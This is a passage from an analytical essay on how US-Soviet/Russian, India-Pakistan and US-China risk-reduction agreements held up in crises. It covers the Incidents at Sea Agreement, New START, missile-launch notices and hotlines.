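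The abeyance also required little of India and was easy to reverse, at least at first. The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney, quoted in Business Today's *A half-measure* (2025), criticised it as "a political gesture rather than a legal action". That may have been part of its appeal. India did not have to cut off any water, which Pakistan had said would mean war, and it could resume sharing data whenever it chose. Reversing course will become harder as India builds more, which is why the arbitrators' order about concrete at Ratle matters.

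The Indus treaty is a difficult case for the optimists because it had two of the features they recommend, a fixed routine and professional custodians. Engineers had exchanged river readings for decades, more often than diplomats exchange nuclear lists, yet India's cabinet stopped the readings before the fighting began. Routine and expertise apparently offer little protection once leaders see an advantage in suspending an agreement. Symmetry, which removes much of that advantage, offered better protection in this comparison.

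But two cases cannot show which difference mattered. All five differences in the table favour the nuclear agreement at least in part, so the outcome would look the same if only one of them had any effect. There are other differences too. India had been trying to revise the water treaty since 2023 but had no similar campaign against the 1988 agreement. The next nuclear list was not due for eight months, so nobody in Delhi had to decide in April 2025 whether to send it.

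The Indus Waters Treaty was just as lopsided during the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999, and India left it in place each time, so its lopsidedness alone does not explain the 2025 suspension. Something else must have changed by then, possibly India's frustration with the treaty, the politics of the Modi government, or the search for ways to punish a nuclear-armed neighbour without invading it.

Agreements that impose equal duties on both sides can also fail. The ceasefire between India and Pakistan along the Line of Control, which dated from 2003 and was renewed in 2021, bound both armies to the same terms. Crisis Group considers that the artillery exchanges of May 2025 effectively ended it. Equal duties may discourage a government from suspending an agreement to gain leverage, but they could not preserve the ceasefire once both armies had started shooting.

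## Cold War rules for naval encounters and nuclear accidents

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their warships and military aircraft when they met on the high seas. Like the Line of Control ceasefire between the Indian and Pakistani armies, it gave both sides the same duties. Its purpose was more modest than the ceasefire's. It was meant to keep crews from ramming or provoking each other into a fight that neither government wanted.

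The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, and the American and Russian navies were still holding its yearly review in 2012. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it "a quiet success for arms control" in 1985. David Winkler, a former American naval officer who wrote a history of the agreement, also considers it a success. The agreement has nearly all the features that optimists recommend: it is narrow and even-handed, follows a yearly routine, and leaves the work to officers who get little press attention.

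### A running game of chicken

Until the mid-1960s, American and Soviet ships met mostly near the Soviet coast. The Soviet navy then began operating across the world's oceans. Its crews harassed American aircraft carriers by aiming weapons at them, firing flares, shining searchlights and manoeuvring dangerously while the carriers were launching planes. The Americans harassed Soviet ships too. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later headed the US Navy, had done so in the Baltic in 1962 and called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". Winkler quotes him in a paper for the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). The Soviet commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, objected particularly to American jets flying low over Soviet ships.

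On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with the American destroyer USS Walker in the Sea of Japan, and another Soviet destroyer hit the Walker the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested that the government consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. President Lyndon Johnson instead proposed talks in April 1968. A month later a Soviet bomber making close passes by the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's whole crew, according to Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Moscow did not accept the offer of talks until November 1970.

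Winkler thinks the Soviet Union had several reasons to change its mind. During the talks, a Soviet captain told an American delegate that his navy had given its new missile ships to officers in their early thirties, some of whom lacked the maturity or skill to handle them safely. Soviet merchant shipping had also grown to more than 13 million tons, and the Soviet navy could not protect it everywhere from American harassment. The navy itself ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and an agreement with the US Navy would raise its standing.

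### What captains had to do

Naval staffs negotiated the text in two nine-day sessions, out of the political limelight, as Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, describes. Gorshkov and the American navy secretary, John Warner, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's summit with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Its main rules were practical:

- Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not get in the way of a formation, or of a ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
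- A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.
- Crews must not stage mock attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up another ship's bridge.
- Pilots must approach with caution, and must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them.
- Each side must give notice, normally three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

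During the first year, the two navies also devised special signals for communicating at sea. American negotiators later borrowed much of the agreement for maritime talks with China but left the signals out, according to the U.S. Naval Institute.

If one navy thought the other had broken a rule, it complained through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each embassy. This kept the first exchange between people who understood ship-handling. After the first Walker collision, by contrast, the United States had protested to the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington, and Congress was soon heatedly debating the collision.

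The two navies also met every year, taking turns as host. Before the first review, in Washington in May 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told his delegation not to boast or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When the Soviet admiral asked about it, Weinel told him the Americans had not finished searching it, and the admiral spent the rest of the visit praising Weinel's honesty. The meeting led to a protocol that banned mock attacks on merchant ships and other non-military vessels.

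The agreement's most important omission was a fixed minimum distance between ships. The Soviet delegates wanted one and kept raising it at later reviews. The Americans refused because it would have hampered their intelligence gathering and might have set an awkward precedent for negotiations on the law of the sea. The agreement therefore told ships to stay "well clear" without specifying a distance, and the officers at each review had to judge what that meant in a particular case. The agreement also does not cover encounters between submerged submarines. Its only rule about submarines requires ships exercising with them to show the proper signals. It applies only on the high seas, so it does not settle who may sail through another country's coastal waters, a question that later became a serious problem.

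### How far the number of incidents fell

Pedrozo gives the usual figures, which he takes from another writer. Two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40. These figures are hard to reconcile with Winkler's own list. Bogart, in *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's 2017 book of the same name, counts just over 300 reportable incidents since 1972, including those with China. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 within eight years, so the two counts must use different definitions of an incident.

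The agreement may also account for less of the fall in incidents than the figures suggest. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) reports that incidents had already declined from late 1968 through 1969, before the two governments began to negotiate, and attributes this partly to American expressions of concern. The lull ended in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in a worldwide exercise. An informal understanding may reduce harassment for a while, but the improvement after 1972 lasted much longer, which is a reason to give the agreement some of the credit. John Lehman, President Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

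### Five tests

| Test | Conduct at sea | Yearly review |
|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean standoff, October 1973 | Aggressive Soviet shadowing, but no serious incident | Held in Moscow in 1974 |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | The Americans complained of eight incidents in April 1980 | Held in Moscow in May 1980 |
| Shooting down of a Korean airliner, September 1983 | Soviet harassment, which stopped after a protest | Held in May 1984 |
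| Killing of Major Nicholson, March 1985 | Not at issue | Disputed |
| Black Sea bumping, February 1988 | Deliberate Soviet collisions, in coastal waters | Held that summer |

Only the first was an acute military crisis between the two countries. The others were periods of anger or short, local confrontations, so they are better evidence about linkage than about behaviour on the edge of war.

#### October 1973

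Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, when the naval agreement was less than seventeen months old. Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides, and nearly 150 of their warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo says the agreement helped prevent any serious incident between the two navies. RealClearHistory's *Yom Kippur War Nearly Brought U.S.-USSR to Blows* (2012) describes a much tenser scene, in which Soviet ships followed the Americans so aggressively that Admiral Daniel Murphy, commander of the US Sixth Fleet, felt he had to respond. Goldstein and Zhukov, in *A Tale of Two Fleets*, used newly available Russian sources and concluded that the standoff was more dangerous than most people had realised.

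These accounts are compatible. The agreement regulated how ships approached each other, but not how many ships either government sent or what their captains would do if war broke out. In such crowded waters, a captain could easily have mistaken a collision for the first attack of a war, so even partial observance of the rules was valuable. Nobody has shown that a particular collision would have happened without the rules.

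The naval agreement had been through only one yearly review when it faced its most dangerous test. This weakens the case for generalizing from India and Pakistan's exchange of nuclear lists, which may have needed years of repetition before it became worth protecting.

### A promise to consult

Nixon and Brezhnev had signed a much more ambitious accord, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, in Washington on 22 June 1973. In its preamble, the two governments expressed a wish to reduce and ultimately eliminate the danger of nuclear war "anywhere in the world" (Federation of American Scientists, 1973). They promised to consult each other urgently if a risk of nuclear conflict appeared.

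Such a risk appeared four months later. The Soviet Union mobilised seven airborne divisions, possibly to intervene on Egypt's side. Nixon responded by raising the alert level of American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy. Washington did not consult Moscow first.

The governments were still talking, and Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had flown to Moscow only a few days earlier to negotiate a ceasefire. But they would have had good reason to discuss a ceasefire even without the June agreement, and at the most dangerous moment each made military preparations that the other was bound to find threatening. Judged by the three tests, the agreement was in force, but it is hard to find anything that either government did because of it.

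One weakness of the June agreement was its vague wording. It did not specify how large a risk triggered the duty to consult, which officials should talk, or how soon. A captain who came too close to a carrier could expect a complaint at the next review, but a president who ordered an alert could say that he was responding to the other side's recklessness. The two agreements also covered different kinds of behavior. A collision at sea would have helped neither government, whereas a nuclear alert was useful because it alarmed the other side. The contrast fits the optimists' preference for narrow agreements, but governments were also more tempted to ignore the June agreement, so narrowness may not be the only reason the naval agreement worked better.

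The two powers already had a narrower nuclear agreement, signed in September 1971. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report alarming signs on their warning systems, such as unidentified objects or interference. They could send urgent notices over the direct link between Moscow and Washington. India and Pakistan's 2007 agreement on accidents imposes a similar duty. The October crisis hardly tested the 1971 agreement, because the danger came from deliberate military moves rather than an accident.

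### Afghanistan and the airliner

After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, US Defense Department officials considered postponing the next naval review or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna. In April 1980 the United States complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed, and Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, as the agreement required.

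*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, then considered postponing the May review. Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley asked the Defense Department to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against a delay because the Soviet Union might say that the Americans had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and because the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County. The department did not approve a delay, and the American delegation went to Moscow on time.

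The Americans showed their displeasure by refusing the lavish outings that usually accompanied the talks. The Soviet officers took offence and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Later reviews stayed frugal. In 1981 the visiting Soviet delegation, whose predecessors had toured New York, was taken to a home and garden store in Virginia. In 1982 the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, barred the American delegates from staying overnight outside Moscow. Cutting the hospitality let the Americans protest without harming the useful part of the agreement.

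On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. The agreement did not protect civilian airliners, but it mattered afterwards, when Soviet ships tried to obstruct American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreed channel. Foley, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet, later summarised the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said that the Soviet ships stopped.

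This is the clearest case of either navy using the agreement to change the other's behaviour during a confrontation. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegates conciliatory at the May 1984 review and said they discussed their conduct very openly. Soviet restraint was uneven, however. In February 1984, between the two events, Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of the American destroyer USS David R. Ray in the Black Sea, and a helicopter came within thirty feet of its deck (Aceves 1993, *Diplomacy at Sea*).

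The next dispute concerned the annual review meeting itself. In March 1985 a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer, and the two governments fell out over that year's naval talks. Because the killing had nothing to do with either navy, this was a clearer case of linkage than the Harlan County dispute. It also showed that the annual meetings were vulnerable to public anger, since people at home may not notice a captain following the rules but can easily object to a delegation of foreign admirals. Lehman's remark about the fall in incidents dates from the same year, so the quarrel did not wipe out the improvement at sea.

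### The Black Sea bumping

On 12 February 1988 two American warships, USS Yorktown and USS Caron, entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets ships cross another country's waters if they do nothing to threaten it. Soviet rules allowed foreign warships to do this only along certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. A Soviet frigate warned the Yorktown by radio that it would strike if the American ship did not leave. The frigate then turned into the Yorktown, damaging its hull and two missile canisters, and a smaller Soviet ship hit the Caron.

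The Caron reported a violation of the naval agreement, but it is doubtful that the agreement applied, because it covered only the high seas and the ships were inside the twelve-mile limit that Moscow claimed. The Soviet action was also deliberate. The Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet political leadership had almost certainly approved it and may have seen minor collisions as a firm but measured response. Aceves describes an earlier case that fits the agreement's prohibitions better. In August 1979, according to Pentagon officials, Soviet warplanes staged more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea.

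The navies held their review that summer. According to McKinney's (2019) book review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, a Soviet admiral called the American operations "unnecessarily provocative", and the American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the two governments settled the dispute in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Soviet Union accepted the right of innocent passage, and the United States said it no longer had reason to demonstrate that right in Soviet waters. McKinney regards this as an implicit exchange. The US State Department gave naval diplomacy less credit, saying that the Soviet Union had negotiated seriously only after the 1988 operation. On either account, diplomats and lawyers had to resolve the dispute because the admirals could not change either country's legal position.

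The bumping also led the two militaries to fill some of the gaps around the naval rules. The United Nations' *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990) gives the official text of an accord that their senior officers signed in Moscow on 12 June 1989. It took effect on 1 January 1990 and covered four peacetime dangers:

- entering the other country's territory by mistake or in an emergency
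- using lasers in ways that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side's forces, in ways that could cause harm, inside areas that the parties had marked for special caution
- interfering with command and control networks in ways that could cause harm

A joint military commission was to oversee compliance. The accord did not address navigation rights, so it would not have settled the dispute off Crimea. The Cold War ended before a serious crisis between the superpowers could test it.

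### Whether officers or interests kept the rules

The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) attributes the agreement's success partly to its management by naval officers rather than career diplomats. According to McKinney, Winkler also considers the attaché channel and the yearly review essential to its durability. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, said the agreement set the Soviet navy apart from the other Soviet services because it dealt directly with the US Navy. Soviet naval officers had a career interest in keeping that relationship and a professional understanding of the danger.

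The rival explanation is that neither navy wanted collisions. Rear Admiral Robert Hilton, another American participant, wrote that neither country wanted to lose valuable ships to a rash officer, or to let an incident grow into a confrontation between governments. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason for the agreement. On this view, officers could run the agreement smoothly because they had little to disagree about.

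The historian Yuan Zhang is more sceptical. Working from American government records of the negotiations, he argues that both sides wanted fewer incidents only on terms that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement merely changed the form of their confrontation. The American refusal to accept fixed distances supports him. Downs and colleagues make a similar objection, that states comply with treaties that require little of them. But under the agreement both navies did give up some behaviour that their crews had found useful. Lehman said in 1983 that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review, and that American pilots had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

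A shared interest in avoiding collisions cannot be the whole explanation, because it existed in 1967 and did not prevent the Walker collisions. A captain may try to make the other ship turn first even when his government wants to avoid a collision. The agreement gave admirals a common standard for restraining their own captains, and it gave the attachés a way to object to conduct before it became a habit. Foley's success in 1983 is good evidence that these arrangements mattered.

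The case that professional ownership keeps the agreement alive is weaker. In 1980 American admirals considered postponing the review, and a lawyer's argument helped keep it on schedule. The engineers who ran the Indus Waters Treaty were also professionals, but they could not stop India's cabinet from suspending it. The evidence about the Soviet navy's attachment to the agreement is also one-sided. It comes mostly from American participants, because Winkler, as McKinney points out, interviewed almost every important one but used almost no Russian sources.

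Shared interest therefore probably did more than the officers to keep the agreement alive, though the officers made it work better from day to day. The Black Sea bumping fits this view, because sixteen years of cordial meetings between the navies did not prevent a small collision once Soviet leaders apparently decided that one would be useful. A better test would be a similar arrangement between two militaries, one of which regularly benefited from dangerous encounters.

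## Arms limits and inspections when relations collapsed

The Incidents at Sea Agreement let both navies keep all their ships, whereas a treaty that limits missiles requires a government to go without weapons it might want against the other side. Inspections also bring the other side's officers onto that government's bases. Sceptics would expect such agreements to fail first in a confrontation, and several have failed, though not always all at once. The American-Russian New START treaty lost its inspections in 2020, its data exchanges in 2023 and its limits in 2026. Washington and Moscow still warn each other of missile tests.

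### SALT II, observed but never ratified

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, with the limit later falling to 2,250. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with several warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Each side would use satellites and listening posts, not inspectors, to check the other's compliance. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on ratification, and the Senate never voted.

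SALT II was therefore never in force, but both governments largely observed it. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, said in 1982 that he would not undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he chose to retire an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over a limit. The treaty required little else. It allowed large increases in warheads, as Downs and colleagues pointed out, and the Soviet Union never made the cut of about 250 launchers and bombers that ratification would have required.

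In May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide American decisions. He accused the Soviet Union of breaking them, partly by building a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one, and by encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests. That November the US Air Force put into service a cruise missile bomber that took the United States one over the ceiling of 1,320.

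The timing of the US breach of the SALT II limits suggests that hostility was not what ended them. The limits lasted through the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the Korean airliner. The United States exceeded them a year after Reagan's first summit with Mikhail Gorbachev, and weeks after the two leaders had discussed deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik. By then the United States had new bombers ready and would have had to scrap older weapons to stay within the ceiling.

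### The 1983 walkout

Soviet and American negotiators began talks in Geneva in November 1981 on intermediate-range missiles in Europe. NATO planned to deploy new American missiles in Europe if the talks failed. The Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November 1983, as the first of these missiles arrived in West Germany. In December, Soviet negotiators also declined to set a date for resuming separate talks on long-range weapons.

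The Soviet Union broke no treaty by leaving the talks, and the walkout did not end all other cooperation. Both governments kept observing most of SALT II, and their navies held the yearly review the following May. Moscow had said it would return only if NATO withdrew the new missiles. It dropped that condition in January 1985, and negotiations on a broader agenda opened in March. These led to the INF Treaty of December 1987, whose inspections were much more intrusive than those of any earlier treaty between the two countries. The walkout was therefore a poor guide to what the two governments could eventually agree on, but it left them without those talks for more than fifteen months of great tension.

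Governments can still stop talks easily. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China held nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023 and then declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. The new US-China dialogue on AI could end the same way.

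### New START, part by part

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, 74 percent below the ceiling in the first START treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. It also limited missiles, launchers and bombers, and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, and met in a joint commission to settle problems. In January 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, according to *Life after New START* by russianforces.

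The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions and flight bans kept its inspectors from travelling on equal terms. In November, Russia also postponed a meeting of the joint commission.

President Vladimir Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said Russia would not resume until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The United States responded by withholding its own half-yearly data in March. In June it stopped most notices about its missiles and launchers and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. American officials described these countermeasures as reversible.

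Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the numerical limits. The US State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but it had high confidence that there was no large-scale breach.

Putin gave two reasons for suspending the treaty. One was linkage, in the form of conditions about Ukraine. He also complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help, and said it was absurd for the United States to ask to inspect such places. The second reason matches Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why states refuse monitoring, but it cannot explain Russia's refusal of inspections in August 2022, because the attacks on the bases began that December.

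New START is also evidence against one of the optimists' hypotheses. The treaty gave both parties the same duties, yet Russia suspended it to gain leverage, and an equal American response did not change Russia's mind. Russian leaders may have expected to lose less than the United States would if the exchanges stopped, because the United States publishes far more about its nuclear forces than Russia does.

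In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Hours later the Pentagon said the two countries had agreed to restore high-level military dialogue, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. As in 1986, the limits ended while the two governments were increasing their contact.

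### Since the limits expired

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) also cites reports that officials meeting in Abu Dhabi had discussed a six-month informal understanding. The Kremlin confirmed that discussion, but Christopher Yeaw, the American official in charge of arms control, said on 17 February that he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Each government is therefore free to expand its forces whenever it likes.

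The United States and Russia have both been preparing new weapons. On 3 March the United States tested a Minuteman III, its land-based long-range missile, with two unarmed re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads. The Air Force said it had scheduled the test years earlier, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026). The test was a reminder that the United States could add warheads to these missiles, which normally carry one each. Hadley's *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (2026) reports that the Air Force may also buy land for 120 new silos for the Minuteman's successor. Satellite pictures suggest that Russia is preparing to deploy the Sarmat, a heavy missile with a record of failed tests, according to Murdoch's *Russia moves troubled Sarmat nuclear missile toward deployment despite repeated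 test failures* (2026).

None of this shows that either country has exceeded the old limits, since new silos and missiles can replace old ones. But satellites can count silos much more easily than the warheads inside a missile. New START's inspectors used to check the number of warheads on missiles they selected. Without those inspections, each government now relies mainly on its own intelligence to judge the other's restraint.

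Diplomacy has not produced a replacement. In September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November, Russia and its allies formally expressed regret that nobody had taken up Russia's proposal to preserve the limits (Sputnik, *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Eight days later, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association notes that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits.

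### Launch notices that still arrive

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a separate agreement on 31 May 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles from land or submarines. The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. The two governments send it through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

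This agreement nearly stopped working in 2023. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, 2023) reports that the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said on 29 March that Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces with the United States, including notices of missile tests. The next day he said that Russia would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement.

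The notices have continued since. Peskov confirmed that the United States had given notice of a Minuteman III test in November 2025, according to CGTN (2025). After the test of March 2026, a month after New START expired, Ryabkov said the 1988 agreement "is working", as B92's *Moscow admits* (2026) reported. These statements confirm only the American notices, but in August 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia also sends notices to Washington on a mutual basis, according to Bakumchenko (2026), in *МИД России назвал несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) also says that both countries have been fulfilling the agreement.

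The foreign ministry made its statement while criticizing the United States, which had just joined 40 other governments in calling on all countries to give at least a day's notice of such launches. Russia dismissed the appeal as legally baseless. Russian officials cited their country's notices as proof that the appeal did not concern Russia, when they could have used the quarrel as an excuse to stop giving them.

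In November 2024, Russia even notified the United States about 30 minutes before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement did not require this, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile. But an American officer watching the launch would not have known where the missile was going, and Russia had good reason to keep anyone from mistaking it for the start of a nuclear attack.

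China has no agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches, although it has one with Russia. When China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific in July 2026, the State Department complained that it had given only hours of notice and too few details. China's ambassador replied that it gave such notices voluntarily and had no obligation to follow a particular form or deadline. It is hard to attribute Russia's different conduct to friendlier relations, since the United States was arming Ukraine against it. Russia had a written duty to give notice and decades of practice in doing so.

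### Inspectors in Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its duties to the agency. American bombers joined the attack nine days later. Iranian officials said that the board had given the attackers a pretext, and some accused the agency of passing information to Israel, which the agency denied. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law, and the inspectors left.

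The inspectors later returned, and by January 2026 they had visited the declared sites that escaped the bombing, but not the three main ones that were hit. They could therefore no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February, partly to dismantle Iran's nuclear programme, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The second war gave Iran even more reason to fear that an inspector's report on what had survived would be used to choose targets. It also made inspection more valuable to everyone else, because bombing cannot establish where the uranium is.

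### The order in which agreements fail

The parts of the American-Russian nuclear relationship failed in a sequence that looks as if it might be general.

| Element | What happened between the United States and Russia |
|---|---|
| Physical access | Stopped in 2020; Russia refused to resume it in 2022 |
| Data exchange | Stopped on both sides in 2023 |
| Numerical limits | Expired in 2026; no known large breach since |
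| Launch notices | Still sent in 2026 |

Each measure's place in the sequence has a plausible explanation. Inspections reveal the most about a base to an enemy, and they depend on visas, flights and cooperative hosts, so even a pandemic can halt them. Data exchanges need no travel but still help a rival track weapons. A government can keep to a limit without revealing anything, and it may be unable to exceed the limit quickly because new missiles take years to build. A launch notice reveals little that the other side's satellites would not soon detect, and it protects the sender from a mistaken response.

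SALT II only partly fits the pattern of verification failing before the limits do. It had no inspectors to expel, but the Soviet Union was already hiding test data before the United States abandoned the limits. The INF Treaty fits badly because the trouble began with the limit itself. Its inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile.

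In Iran's case, the limits broke down before the inspections did. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits on enriched uranium in 2019. It did not substantially cut inspectors' access until 2021, and it allowed basic inspections until the attacks of 2025. Iran was exceeding the limits to pressure other governments, and the inspectors' reports made its breaches visible and credible. It suspended cooperation only after the attacks, when its officials were accusing the inspection agency of helping the attackers.

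The sequence may also be partly misleading. Everyone knows at once when an inspector is turned away, but a government could load extra warheads onto its missiles for months before anyone noticed, so limits will tend to look more durable than they are. Ryabkov's statement in March 2023 shows that the launch notices could easily have ended before the limits. Russia could suspend New START and still keep sending the notices because a separate agreement also required them.

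## Crisis lines: when rivals answered and when they did not

A crisis line, often called a hotline, is a direct link between leaders or military commands for urgent messages. It depends on people choosing to use it, unlike missile launch notices, which officers send because a rule requires them to.

American and Soviet leaders exchanged 21 messages over their hotline during the Six-Day War in 1967. Indian and Pakistani officers agreed to a ceasefire over theirs in 2025, but India apparently did not use it in 2022 to explain a stray missile. Chinese leaders have declined American calls several times.

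| Link | Who staffs it | What keeps it in use | Who may send | Record in crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington line (1963) | Military operators and translators, day and night | Hourly test messages | The two leaders | Heavy use in June 1967; no known use in the scare of November 1983 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (opened 1988) | Duty officers in the US State Department and Russian Defence Ministry | Notices that agreements require | Officials of either government | Still running after 2022, with less traffic |
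| India-Pakistan military line (after the 1971 war) | Army duty officers | A call every Tuesday | The two armies' operations chiefs | Used in 1999 and 2025; no known use after the missile accident of 2022 |
| US-China lines (1998 and 2008) | On the Chinese side, a communications office serving the Communist Party leadership | Occasional calls by appointment | Presidents and defence chiefs | No prompt answer in 1999, 2001 or 2023; calls accepted in 2020 and 2021 |

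### Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated over links that were much too slow. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent telegrams home through the commercial company Western Union, and its staff could only hope that the messenger would not stop on the way. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which outlined a settlement, took roughly half a day to reach Kennedy. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles and announced the decision on Radio Moscow because a broadcast was faster than the diplomatic route.

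The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct line on 30 August 1963. It carried teletype messages instead of speech, so nobody had to interpret an angry voice on the spot. Each leader wrote in his own language, and translators worked at the receiving end. The American terminal was in the Pentagon. Every hour one side sent the other a test message, often a passage of literature with no political meaning. In 1965 a farmer in Finland cut the cable with his plough. The governments later added satellite links, fax and email.

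The hotline's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message within hours. Four years of hourly tests had kept the machines working, but the people who would write the messages had not rehearsed. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, later recalled his surprise that the duty officer had called him instead of the White House. The American operators asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin and were told "Comrade". According to Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, the Soviet side then wondered whether President Lyndon Johnson was making fun of them.

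Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty. Israel said it had misidentified the ship. American carriers launched aircraft towards the ship while Soviet vessels were watching the fleet. Johnson told Kosygin over the line that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked him to inform the others concerned. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. This is a rare case in which a dated message sent during the fighting can be shown to have led the recipient to act.

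The line also carried a threat on 10 June, when Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take action, "including military", if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that those words were translated correctly. Johnson replied calmly about his efforts to stop the fighting, but he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet to move closer to Syria, knowing that Soviet ships would notice. The fighting ended that day. It is hard to say how much the messages contributed, since Israel had by then taken most of the ground it wanted.

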